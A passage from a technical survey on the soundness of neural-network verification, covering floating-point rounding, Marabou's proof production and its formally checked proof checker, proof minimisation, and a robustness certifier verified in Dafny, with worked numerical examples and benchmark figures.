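This supports the view that rounding rarely produces a wrong verdict on an ordinary network, but the evidence is weaker for α,β-CROWN. Murray's certifier is conservative, so the properties it proves usually hold with margin to spare, whereas branch-and-bound can prove properties that hold by only a small margin. Murray's search could also have missed failures.

### What the remedies cover

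Outward rounding prevents rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic from invalidating its proofs. It also accounts for rounding errors in the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as that network, which is possible only if the network always adds numbers in a known order. PyRAT is the only VNN-COMP 2026 entrant whose developers claim floating-point soundness, and they claim it only for CPUs. The usual GPU matrix routines round to the nearest number, so a developer would have to write new routines or add an allowance for error afterwards.

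Such an allowance can cover every order of addition at once. A standard result says that, however a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For the sum with 512 ones, this comes to about 1,026. A verifier that allowed for an error of that size around 512 would include 0 and would not miss the backdoor. If the allowance includes the verifier's own rounding as well, it deals with both sources of error, at least for the stated precision.

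Accounting for rounding errors can make a verifier much less useful, because the allowance grows with the width of the network and accumulates from layer to layer. The clearest measurement is of lost certificates rather than added running time. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding on the GPU, with 32-bit numbers on five image classifiers. On four of them it could certify almost nothing. Even after he modified it to allow for less rounding than it should, it lost most of its certificates on three of the five. An explainer that relies on such a verifier must keep a pixel in its explanation whenever the verifier fails to certify that the pixel can be dropped.

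A verifier can instead use a fixed safety margin, for example accepting a proof only if the predicted class leads by at least 0.0001. This takes no extra computing time and probably covers both sources of error on most ordinary networks. But it guarantees nothing unless someone proves that the errors are smaller than the margin, and it would not stop a backdoor that changes the output by a large amount.

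The bank could instead make its deployment predictable by fixing the order of operations. This specifies which calculation the verifier must cover, but it doesn't correct the verifier's own rounding. According to *TAO* (2025), software that gives reproducible results on GPUs has a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

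The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. The result then applies to the deployed program, as long as the compiler and hardware preserve its arithmetic. General-purpose software verifiers still do poorly at this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 verification tasks. In its best configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, leaving 750 undecided. CBMC answered 375 correctly but 69 incorrectly.

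The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "holds" answer. A checker that uses exact arithmetic could then reject an answer that depended on the verifier's rounding. It could also catch a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA, if it read the network file itself and did not rely on the same library. But if the proof describes the network in real numbers, the checker would accept it even if the network behaves differently on the bank's GPU.

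## Marabou: a fast verifier with a proved proof checker

Marabou, a neural-network verifier written in C++, can write a checkable proof when it reports that a property holds. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* and knew of no other verifier that had it at the time. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe Marabou as a complex multi-platform library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly. They instead proved the correctness of the central part of a program that checks Marabou's proofs.

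### How Marabou decides a query

Marabou searches for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if there is none. Desmartin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, f₁ = max(0, z₁),

z₂ = x₂ − x₁, f₂ = max(0, z₂),

and its output is y = 2f₂ − f₁. Suppose that an output between 4 and 5 would be dangerous. Marabou writes the sums as equations with zero on the right:

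1. 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
3. 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0

It also computes a range for every variable. Here f₁ lies between 0 and 3, f₂ lies between 0 and 1, and a dangerous y lies between 4 and 5.

Marabou then leaves out the two max conditions and passes the equations and ranges to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. If simplex finds no solution, no dangerous input exists, because leaving out conditions can only add solutions. If simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the max conditions, that solution is a counterexample. If the solution violates a max condition, Marabou splits on a neuron, as α,β-CROWN does, and runs simplex on the "on" and "off" cases.

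With a dangerous range of 4 to 5, simplex finds no solution, so Marabou stops. With a range of 1.5 to 2, simplex can return x₁ = x₂ = 0, f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 and y = 2. This satisfies all three equations, but z₂ is 0, so f₂ should be 0 too. Marabou then splits on the second neuron. If it is off, f₂ = 0 and y cannot be positive. If it is on, f₂ = x₂ − x₁. The first neuron is always on because 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative. This gives y = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1. No input reaches 1.5 in either case.

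Simplex is slower than α,β-CROWN's straight-line bounds, but when it finds no solution, it can supply a short reason.

### The Farkas lemma

The reason comes from the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Let x be the list of all variables, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u, and let A be the table of coefficients, so that the equations together read A·x = 0. In the form that Isac, Barrett and their co-authors use, exactly one of these statements is true:

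- Some x with l ≤ x ≤ u satisfies A·x = 0.
- Some vector w, with one number per equation, satisfies wᵀ·A·x < 0 for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u.

The vector w contains a multiplier for each equation. Every equation has zero on the right, so the weighted sum of their left sides must also equal zero. If that sum is negative for every x within the bounds, no x within the bounds satisfies the equations. The lemma guarantees that such a w exists whenever there is no solution, and Isac and colleagues show how to build it while simplex runs.

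For the range from 4 to 5, w = (0, 0, 1) is enough. It takes the third equation once and ignores the others. The left side, 2f₂ − f₁ − y, is largest when f₂ is as large as possible and f₁ and y are as small as possible:

2·1 − 0 − 4 = −2.

The equation requires this quantity to be 0, so no input produces a dangerous output. A checker can confirm this without implementing simplex, by multiplying, adding, and checking the sign of the result.

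For the range from 1.5 to 2, the proof needs one vector per case. In the "off" case, (0, 0, 1) works again and gives 2·0 − 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. The "on" case adds two equations, f₁ − z₁ = 0 and f₂ − z₂ = 0. The vector (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) combines all five equations into x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0, whose left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

### Proof trees

The full proof is a tree that follows Marabou's search. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf holds a vector. The checker confirms that the two branches at each split are the "on" and "off" cases of the same neuron, and that the vector in every leaf gives a negative number.

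The tree also contains *lemmas*, which record bounds that Marabou derived from a max condition. Suppose f = max(0, z), the current upper bound on z is 7, and Marabou derives an upper bound of 5 on f. It can then lower the bound on z to 5, since z never exceeds f. The equations alone do not always justify such steps, so each lemma includes the name of a rule from a fixed list and a vector that proves the bound to which the rule is applied.

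Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for airborne collision avoidance. They checked four properties of each network, and Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The overhead stayed low partly because they kept two vectors for each variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its lower bound. They updated these vectors as the bounds changed instead of storing a proof every time Marabou tightened a bound, which can happen thousands of times in one run.

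The 5.7% probably understates the full overhead. Some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds could not yet produce proofs, so the researchers switched them off for the experiments. A user who wanted proofs would also have lost whatever speed those methods provide.

Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, from 16 of the 113 queries. The researchers passed each leaf to cvc5, a solver for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic, which usually avoids rounding errors. It confirmed within 20 seconds per leaf that none had a solution. Marabou's answers on these leaves were therefore right, although its vectors were wrong, probably because of rounding. The check was needed to find these leaves because tools like cvc5 are far too slow to solve whole queries.

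Before the search starts, Marabou preprocesses the network and the property into equations and bounds. The proof covers only what happens afterwards, so a mistake in preprocessing would lead to a valid proof about a different network, much as a mistranslated forest leads to a valid SAT proof about a different forest.

### A checker with a proved core

The checker from 2022 was a C++ program that had not been proved correct and that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and his co-authors replaced it with Imarabou, which they wrote in Imandra. Imandra is both a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml, and a theorem prover, so its proofs apply to the program that runs. It also calculates with exact numbers of any length, so rounding cannot turn a slightly positive sum into a negative one.

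They restated the Farkas lemma in a form that earlier work in Isabelle, Coq and ACL2 had found easier to prove. The checker adds multiples of the equations to non-negative multiples of the bounds. If the variables cancel and a negative number remains, there is no solution. For the range from 4 to 5, this looks as follows:

(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(1 − f₂) + (f₁ − 0) + (y − 4) = −2.

For a dangerous input, the first bracket would be 0 and the other three would be at least 0, so they could not add up to −2.

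The word "certified" in the paper's title applies to this core and not yet to the whole checker.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A negative sum of this kind rules out every solution | Proved in Imandra |
| If the checker accepts a leaf, that leaf's equations and bounds have no solution | Proved in Imandra |
| The "on" and "off" cases of a neuron cover every possibility | Proved in Imandra |
| Each of Marabou's eight rules for lemmas is valid | Proved in Imandra |
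| Marabou's vectors can always be converted into the new form | Proved on paper |
| If the checker accepts a whole tree, the query has no solution | Left to future work |

The paper proof is not a serious weakness, because Imarabou checks the converted result. A mistake in the conversion should at worst make Imarabou reject a valid proof.

The missing theorem matters more, because a program can combine correct parts incorrectly. Suppose a bug made the code use the bounds of the "off" case, in which f₂ = 0, for both branches. Someone could then submit a "proof" that y never lies between 0.5 and 1, with the vector (0, 0, 1) in both leaves. Each leaf would give 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the checker would accept the proof even though the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 produces y = 1. Every statement marked as proved in the table would still be true. There is no sign that Imarabou has this bug, but only the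 missing theorem would rule out all bugs of this kind.

Users of Imarabou also have to trust Imandra, the equations, and the program that converts Marabou's output into Imandra's format. Imarabou receives the equations from Marabou and does not read the network file, so it cannot detect a preprocessing mistake.

### What exact arithmetic and lists cost

Tests of an earlier version of the checker show where it spends its time. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) tried storing vectors as ordinary OCaml lists and as sparse vectors, which omit zeros and keep the remaining entries in a search tree. They ran both versions on five ACAS Xu proofs, with and without checking the lemmas. The averages below are calculated from their timings.

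| Checker | Lemmas accepted unchecked | Everything checked |
|---|---|---|
| C++, floating-point numbers | not reported | 8 s |
| Imandra, lists | 231 s | 1,183 s |
| Imandra, sparse vectors | 26 s | 6,757 s |

When it checked everything, the version with lists took about 150 times as long as the C++ program. Accepting lemmas without checking them saves most of that time but loses the guarantee, because a single false bound can make any leaf look contradictory.

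The researchers focused on verifying the version that uses lists, because Imandra already includes proved functions and theorems for lists. Lists still made some proofs harder, since the code has to handle two lists of different lengths even if this never happens in practice.

Sparse vectors were much faster until the checker also had to check lemmas, which made them the slowest option. (The closing sentence of the 2023 paper reverses this.) The slowdown probably comes from inefficient code for checking lemmas rather than from sparse vectors themselves, and the researchers planned to look for the inefficiency.

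Desmartin and colleagues tested Imarabou on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. The C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,100 times as long. Both accepted all 90 proofs. This ratio isn't comparable with the earlier factor of 150 because the proofs and the programs were different.

The researchers expected exact arithmetic to be slower, but they believe much of the difference in speed comes from data structures chosen to make proofs easier. The 2023 timings support this to some extent. When the exact checker used sparse vectors and skipped checking the lemmas, it took only two to three times as long as the C++ program on four of the five proofs. This comparison favors the exact checker, because the C++ program also checked the lemmas. Still, it suggests that exact arithmetic alone doesn't account for a 2,100-fold difference.

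### Smaller proofs

Large proofs are a problem even before anyone checks them, because Marabou has to keep them in memory. Their size depends heavily on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. A method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, so developers can only hope to shorten typical proofs.

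*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on ACAS Xu. The average proof contained 302,021 vectors, each with one entry per equation. A network with 300 neurons leads to about 600 equations, so the vectors would take up about 1.4 GB if Marabou stored every entry in eight bytes. Without minimisation, Marabou exceeded its 16 GB memory limit on 57 of the 180 queries.

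Most of the vectors belong to lemmas that the final contradiction never uses. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the new algorithm marks the lemmas that the leaf's vector depends on, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. Marabou can delete the unmarked lemmas as soon as it has finished with that part of the tree.

The algorithm can also drop some lemmas that the proof does use. In the toy network, the third equation gave −2, but any negative number would have been a contradiction. Suppose Marabou had used a lemma to lower the limit on f₂ from 1.5 to 1. Without it, the sum would be 2·1.5 − 0 − 4 = −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

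The published pseudocode for this step mistakenly drops a lemma even when that brings the sum to exactly zero. If the limit on f₂ without the lemma were 2, the sum would be 2·2 − 0 − 4 = 0, and f₂ = 2, f₁ = 0, y = 4 would satisfy the equation without contradiction. The actual program may handle this case correctly. If it does not, the checker will reject the proof, so the user might lose a correct answer but would not accept a false one. PyXAI had no such protection when it mishandled ties.

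The researchers tested several variants, and the table shows the one that also takes into account how many further lemmas each deletion would make unnecessary. The image queries test whether small changes can make the network classify a handwritten digit as one particular other digit. All figures are averages over queries that every variant solved.

| | ACAS Xu, original | ACAS Xu, minimised | Images, original | Images, minimised |
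|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the proof | 302,021 | 53,145 | 49,202 | 11,550 |
| Time to verify | 266 s | 288 s | 1,278 s | 1,406 s |
| Time to check | 66 s | 8 s | 1,633 s | 365 s |

Across all six sets of problems, this variant made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking about 30% to 88% faster. It increased verification time by a reported 7% to 20%. On the images, checking the original proofs took longer than solving the queries, so the 2022 finding that checking is faster does not hold for every network.

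The memory savings may matter most. When Marabou only deleted unused lemmas, it never ran out of memory on ACAS Xu, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. This added a small overhead to each query but let Marabou answer more of them, proving 107 properties instead of 82.

These measurements used Marabou's C++ checker. Imarabou might benefit even more, because the 2023 version, which used lists, spent about 80% of its time on lemmas. Nobody appears to have measured this.

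### Proofs that guide the search

Proofs can also make the verifier faster. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL sets neurons to on or off, and Marabou searches for a contradiction in the resulting equations. When Marabou finds one, PICID uses the proof to identify which of those settings the contradiction depends on.

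In the toy network with the range from 1.5 to 2, the contradiction in the "off" case depends only on the second neuron being off. PICID would therefore add a constraint to the SAT solver that this neuron must be on. In a larger network with 20 other undecided neurons, such a constraint would rule out about a million combinations. Without the proof, the verifier could rule out only the one combination that had failed.

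PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logic and arithmetic, so users don't have to rely on a checker written by Marabou's developers. Each proof combines the SAT solver's log, which covers the splits, with Farkas vectors, which cover the arithmetic. Carcara, an independent checker written in Rust, checks the combined proof using exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but existing tools can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle, and some of these proofs into Rocq.

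More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. Isac and colleagues also found one query on which PICID gave a wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error. Before it writes a vector, PICID tests whether the vector produces a contradiction. If the test fails, it marks the step in the proof as a "hole", which a more precise solver can later fill or refute. A user who accepts a proof with holes is trusting the verifier at the steps where its arithmetic failed this test.

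The researchers report that PICID is much faster than the existing tools that produce comparable proofs. It still does not cover preprocessing, and it supports only networks whose neurons compute max(0, z).

### Proofs for competition networks

Marabou can produce proofs for some of the smaller networks in VNN-COMP. The proof-minimisation study includes every VNN-COMP problem set to which the proof-producing version of Marabou reasonably scales. The largest network it describes is the image classifier, with seven layers of 250 neurons, or about 570,000 weights if fully connected. VGGNet16, which α,β-CROWN can handle, is about 240 times as large.

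Farkas vectors work for neurons whose graphs consist of straight pieces, such as max(0, z), but not directly for tanh or the smooth functions in vision transformers. The false answers that SoundnessBench exposed in the 2023 version of Marabou were on networks that use these functions, so Marabou's proofs could not have caught them.

At least one strong competitor, NeuralSAT, can write proofs. According to Isac and colleagues, much of its speed comes from techniques that are harder to prove, and its proofs leave out more detail. The proofs have their own format, and NeuralSAT's checker uses floating-point numbers, so it is open to the kind of rounding error that Imarabou was designed to avoid. Because of technical difficulties, Isac and colleagues generated NeuralSAT proofs for only one set of problems.

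It appears mathematically possible for α,β-CROWN to produce similar proofs. It closes each case with a linear inequality, as in the two-neuron network in the previous section, and a Farkas vector can express that argument. The checker would need an extra rule for the straight line above the graph of max(0, z), because Marabou's eight rules only bound single variables.

The practical obstacles are larger. α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a GPU, and it would have to save enough information about each one to reconstruct the argument. That could take up much of the memory it needs for large batches. A developer could send cases that failed an exact check to a slower, more precise solver, as the 2022 study did with its 77 failed leaves, but this would only be practical if failures were rare.

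An explainer might not have to wait for this. As with forests, only the final set of features needs a proof that it suffices, so the explainer could use α,β-CROWN to choose which pixels to drop and Marabou to prove that the rest are enough. For a digit classifier, that proof takes nine queries, one for each wrong digit. The guarantee would apply to the network in exact arithmetic. At the average time for the image queries, producing the proofs would take about three and a half hours, and checking them with the C++ checker would take another 55 minutes. Running Marabou on all 784 pixels at the same speed would take more than eleven days for one of the nine digits, though many of those queries would be easier because they change only a few pixels.

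## A robustness certifier verified in Dafny

Marabou's developers proved the core of a checker correct, but not the verifier itself. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) went further with a different kind of tool and verified the certifier's own code. The certifier tries to show that a given output of a neural network is robust. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

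This was feasible because the chosen method is easy to prove correct. Unlike α,β-CROWN, the Dafny certifier never splits a problem into cases. It multiplies matrices once per network, and after that it only compares numbers. The tradeoff is that it is useful only for networks trained with this method in mind.

### A speed limit on the scores

The method comes from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a quantity can change as the input moves. For each pair of classes i and j, the method computes a bound Lᵢⱼ on the gap between their scores, so that moving the input by a distance of at most ε changes the gap by at most ε × Lᵢⱼ. If N(x) is the list of scores for input x and j is the predicted class, the output is certified robust when

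N(x)ⱼ − N(x)ᵢ > ε × Lᵢⱼ for every other class i.

No other class's score can then reach the predicted class's score for any input within distance ε. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 to change by about 0.01 each.

The bounds come from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the matrix's *operator norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The step max(0, z) that follows in the hidden layers never moves two values further apart, so those layers can stretch a change in the input by no more than the product of their norms. In the last layer, each class has a row of weights, and the length of the difference between two rows limits how fast the gap between those classes' scores can change as the layer's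 input changes.

Suppose the norms of the hidden layers multiply to 2, and the last layer has rows (1, 3) for class A, (1, 1) for B and (−2, −1) for C. The rows for A and B differ by (0, 2), which has length 2, so their bound is 2 × 2 = 4. The rows for A and C differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so their bound is 10. If an input reaches the last layer as (0.2, 0.9), the scores are 2.9 for A, 1.1 for B and −1.3 for C.

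| Rival of A | Gap | Bound | Possible change at ε = 0.3 | Possible change at ε = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.72 |
| C | 4.2 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The output is certified robust at 0.3 but not at 0.43. C causes the failure despite having the lowest score, because the gap between A and C can close faster.

A cruder version of the rule, which Leino and colleagues also describe, bounds each score's change separately and adds the two bounds. In this example, A's score can change at a rate of 6.3 and B's at 2.8, so at ε = 0.3 the gap would have to exceed 2.7. It is only 1.8, so the output would fail. The separate bounds don't account for the weight of 1 that A and B share, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

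An output can fail the test and still be robust. The product of norms assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can, which rarely happens in all layers at once. The bound also has to hold for all inputs, not only those near x. Other methods compute a tighter, local bound around each input, but have to recompute it for each new input. With global bounds, Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in 0.4 seconds. Two earlier methods took 5.8 seconds and 42 minutes.

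Global bounds are useless on an ordinary network. Leino and colleagues found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had a global bound above ten million, so none of its outputs could be certified. They therefore built the test into training by adding an extra class meaning "not certified". This class is never the right answer, so training penalises every output that fails the test. This reduced the bound to 15.8. The resulting classifier was right on 77.0% of the test images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Its *verified robust accuracy*, the share of images on which it was both right and certified robust, was 58.4%.

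### Flaws in the unverified tool

Leino and colleagues proved on paper that their rule is correct. Tobler and colleagues examined the code that implements the rule and found three ways to make the code certify outputs that are not robust.

One flaw was in the calculation of Lipschitz constants. The code repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length, and it adds 10⁻⁹ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹. The rescaled vector is then too short, which makes the final estimate too low.

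To measure the effect, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and altered its weights without meaningfully changing its true Lipschitz constants. The tool reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. But the researchers found that 8,682 of the 10,000 test images could be misclassified after a change within that distance, though the tool had certified all 8,682, so the true figure is at most 13.2%. An expert might have been suspicious of the reported accuracy, since the best network that Leino and colleagues had trained for this distance reached only 62.8%. A customer who downloaded the altered model and ran the tool to check the seller's claims would have had no such warning.

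The flaw in the test itself resembles PyXAI's mishandling of ties. The code has to exclude the predicted class from its own list of rivals, but it excluded every class whose score *equalled* the highest score. If all scores are equal, no rivals remain, and the tool certifies the output at any distance. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes, so the smallest change can alter the prediction. Two classes that tie for first place would likewise not count as rivals of each other. Exact ties are rare in normal use, but the researchers found inputs that produce them for all three of their image classifiers.

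The remaining flaw comes from floating-point numbers. When weights are extremely small, intermediate results are too small for the 32-bit format and become zero. The tool then computes a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that the scores never change, so it certifies everything. More careful code could make this less likely, but Tobler and colleagues consider the problem inherent in floating-point arithmetic.

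### Why the usual estimate is unsafe

Even without these flaws, the tool's bounds would not be guaranteed. It estimates operator norms by *power iteration*, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix and Mᵀ its transpose. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the program reports how much M stretches it. Since M's norm is the most it can stretch any vector, the estimate approaches the norm from below, but a certifier needs a number at least as large as the norm.

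Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, a 2023 method that approaches the operator norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose operator norm is the square of M's, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring.

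The difference shows up in a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. In the table, power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

From the vector (0, 1), power iteration would return 1 however long it ran, although a random start makes this very unlikely.

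Leino and colleagues knew that a shortened power iteration might not give an upper bound. They used it only during training, where a wrong value does little harm, and advised running the method to convergence before certifying anything. This makes the error tiny, but the estimate is still slightly too low. In practice, the product of norms probably overestimates the network's true sensitivity by more than enough to compensate. But no theorem guarantees this, and a verifier like Dafny requires a proof.

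### The program and its proof

A Dafny programmer writes ordinary code and states what each method requires and ensures. Dafny turns these statements into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver can't prove something, the programmer adds intermediate lemmas. This usually takes less manual proof than Coq, but no small kernel checks the result, so the user has to trust the solver and Dafny's translation into logic, as well as the compiler.

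After training, the certifier computes a bound for every pair of classes and stores the bounds in a table. Then, for each output, it runs the test from the worked example. The theorem about this test is that if the table contains valid bounds for the network and the test succeeds for a list of scores, then any input that produced those scores is robust at distance ε. The test takes so little computation because it uses neither the input nor the network.

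A separate theorem guarantees that the bounds are valid. Its proof starts from the last layer, where the length of the difference between two rows is a valid bound. A lemma shows that multiplying a valid bound by the norm of the preceding layer gives a valid bound for the network that includes that layer. The program's loop performs this multiplication once per layer until it reaches the input.

The flaws in the earlier tool would have made this proof fail. If a programmer added 10⁻⁹ in the wrong place, Dafny could not prove that the result is at least as large as the operator norm. The Dafny version's test excludes the predicted class by its position in the list, so a class that ties with it has a gap of 0 and the output fails the test.

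Exact fractions are never rounded to zero, but each step of Gram iteration roughly doubles their length, so after 12 steps they would be about 4,000 times as long. The certifier therefore rescales the matrix after each step and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It also computes an upper limit on the amount truncated and adds this to the final bound.

Square roots need similar care because most cannot be written as fractions. The certifier uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for the square root of x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first guess is too high, every later one is at least as large as the true root, so the program can stop at any point and still have a safe value. It stops when a step changes the guess by less than 10⁻¹¹.

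This makes the result very imprecise for tiny numbers. On a toy network with a true constant of about 2 × 10⁻³⁸, the old tool computed 0 and the verified one returned about 7 × 10⁻¹². The verified bound is far too high, but the only harm an excessive bound can do is make the tool withhold a certificate it could have given.

The researchers also avoided much of the slowness that lists caused in Marabou's checker. They specified matrix multiplication with immutable sequences but wrote the most time-consuming routine with arrays and proved that it gives the same results. The routine calculates only half of each product, because the other half is its mirror image.

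The Dafny proof takes three mathematical facts as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration relies on. All three are textbook results, so the main risk is that one of them is stated incorrectly in Dafny.

### Bounds, running times and accuracy

Tobler and colleagues trained three classifiers using Leino and colleagues' method, and ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The figures for the unverified tool are calculated from the published differences.

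| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers / neurons | 8 / 1,024 | 12 / 1,664 | 8 / 1,536 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Distance ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |
| Certified robust, verified certifier | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified robust, unverified tool | 95.76% | 83.70% | 46.42% |
| Verified robust accuracy, verified certifier | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
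| Verified robust accuracy, unverified tool | 95.41% | 79.57% | 36.17% |

The verified tool certifies almost as many images as the unverified one, which certifies about two more out of 10,000 on MNIST and about 30 more on CIFAR-10. Some of these extra certificates may be false, and others may be true but narrowly missed by the verified bounds. The small difference suggests that the unverified tool's flaws hardly matter for networks that nobody has tampered with.

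The method itself misses more robust outputs on some tasks than on others. Tobler and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifier with several standard methods and found that at most 97.46% of the test images could be robust, so the certifier misses at most 1.72% of the test images. The bounds are much looser on CIFAR-10. Murray, one of the certifier's developers, later attacked the same CIFAR-10 network and showed that 33.4% of the test images are not robust. The certifier rejects another 20.5% even though no attack on them succeeded.

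Certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading the scores from text and printing the answer. For comparable networks, Tobler and colleagues cite median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other approaches. Those times come from a different study, so the comparison is rough. But the Dafny program's time depends only on the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

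The 19-hour computation for CIFAR-10 is needed only once for a given set of weights. Spread over a million outputs, it adds 0.07 seconds to each. A company that retrained its network every night would find the 19 hours much harder to accept, because it would have to compute new bounds each time.

### How much of the delay was necessary

The time to compute the bounds grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values and MNIST images have 784, so based on input size alone, the computation should take about 60 times as long for CIFAR-10. The measured factor is 67.

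Much of this work was avoidable. The certifier starts by computing MᵀM, which has 3,072 rows and columns for the first CIFAR-10 layer. A matrix and its transpose have the same operator norm, so the certifier could have used MMᵀ, which has only 512 rows and columns. For this layer, the smaller matrix needs over 100 times fewer multiplications, which would probably cut the 19 hours to well under an hour, even with exact fractions. This change would require one more lemma or axiom.

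Murray's later certifier makes this change and also does the multiplications in 64-bit floating-point numbers, adding an upper limit on the rounding error to the result. It computes the CIFAR-10 bounds in 19.5 seconds on a newer laptop, and they agree with the exact bounds to about ten digits. Murray proved the method in Rocq, but the program that runs is unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues suggest that Dafny's compiler could keep the code verified by replacing fractions with interval arithmetic that rounds outwards.

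### What the theorem leaves out

The most important gap is in the specification, which describes a network that computes with real numbers. The certifier's own arithmetic is exact, but the deployed network rounds its results. Szász and colleagues raise the same problem for other verifiers.

Murray searched this certifier for failures caused by rounding. On the three original networks, he found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the standard distances, he refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on an MNIST network that he had altered to amplify rounding errors, and 370, or 7.9%, on a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network. The Dafny theorem remains true in all these cases because it does not cover networks that round.

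The certifier also supports few kinds of network. Every layer must be dense, meaning that each neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, and the hidden neurons must compute max(0, z). The specification doesn't allow biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum. Tobler and colleagues expect these to be easy to add, which is plausible because a constant cancels when two scores are subtracted. Supporting convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, may also be possible.

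This restriction lowers verified robust accuracy far more than the proof does. In 2025, the best verified robust accuracy from an unverified certifier for CIFAR-10 at the same distance was 78.1%, more than twice the Dafny certifier's 35.95%. The networks used with the unverified certifiers have more advanced designs and are about 30 percentage points more accurate to begin with. For MNIST, where a dense network is good enough, the best result from an unverified certifier was only 0.3 percentage points higher than the Dafny certifier's.

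### Where the trade pays off

The Dafny certifier suits a small dense network that makes many decisions over a long time. A bank's loan model could fit this description. With 30 features instead of 3,072, the first layer would take little time, and dense networks are a natural choice for tables of data. Murray tried the same certification rule on a table of physics measurements with 28 features. In exact arithmetic, it certified 83% of 500,000 test cases, although the network was right on only 72%. The bank would still have to accept any accuracy lost by training for small Lipschitz bounds.

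The certifier is less useful to an explainer. If it certifies an image at distance ε, an explainer that considers only changes within that distance has nothing to do, because no pixel needs to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the explainer has to check what happens when only some of the pixels can change, and the certifier has no option for that.

Such an explainer is mathematically possible. Fixing a pixel removes a column from the first weight matrix, which cannot increase its norm, and leaves the norms of the other layers unchanged. The explainer could therefore reuse most of the stored calculation and recompute one norm for each pixel it tries to drop. A 28-by-28 image would require 784 new norms, so the explainer would need the faster calculation to be practical. Loose bounds would also tend to make its explanations longer than necessary.

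## Proving the algorithm and running fast unverified code

Murray's certifier is far faster than the Dafny one, partly because he proved only the method and left the calculation to unverified Python. Other projects also prove the mathematics and leave the arithmetic to an optimised library.

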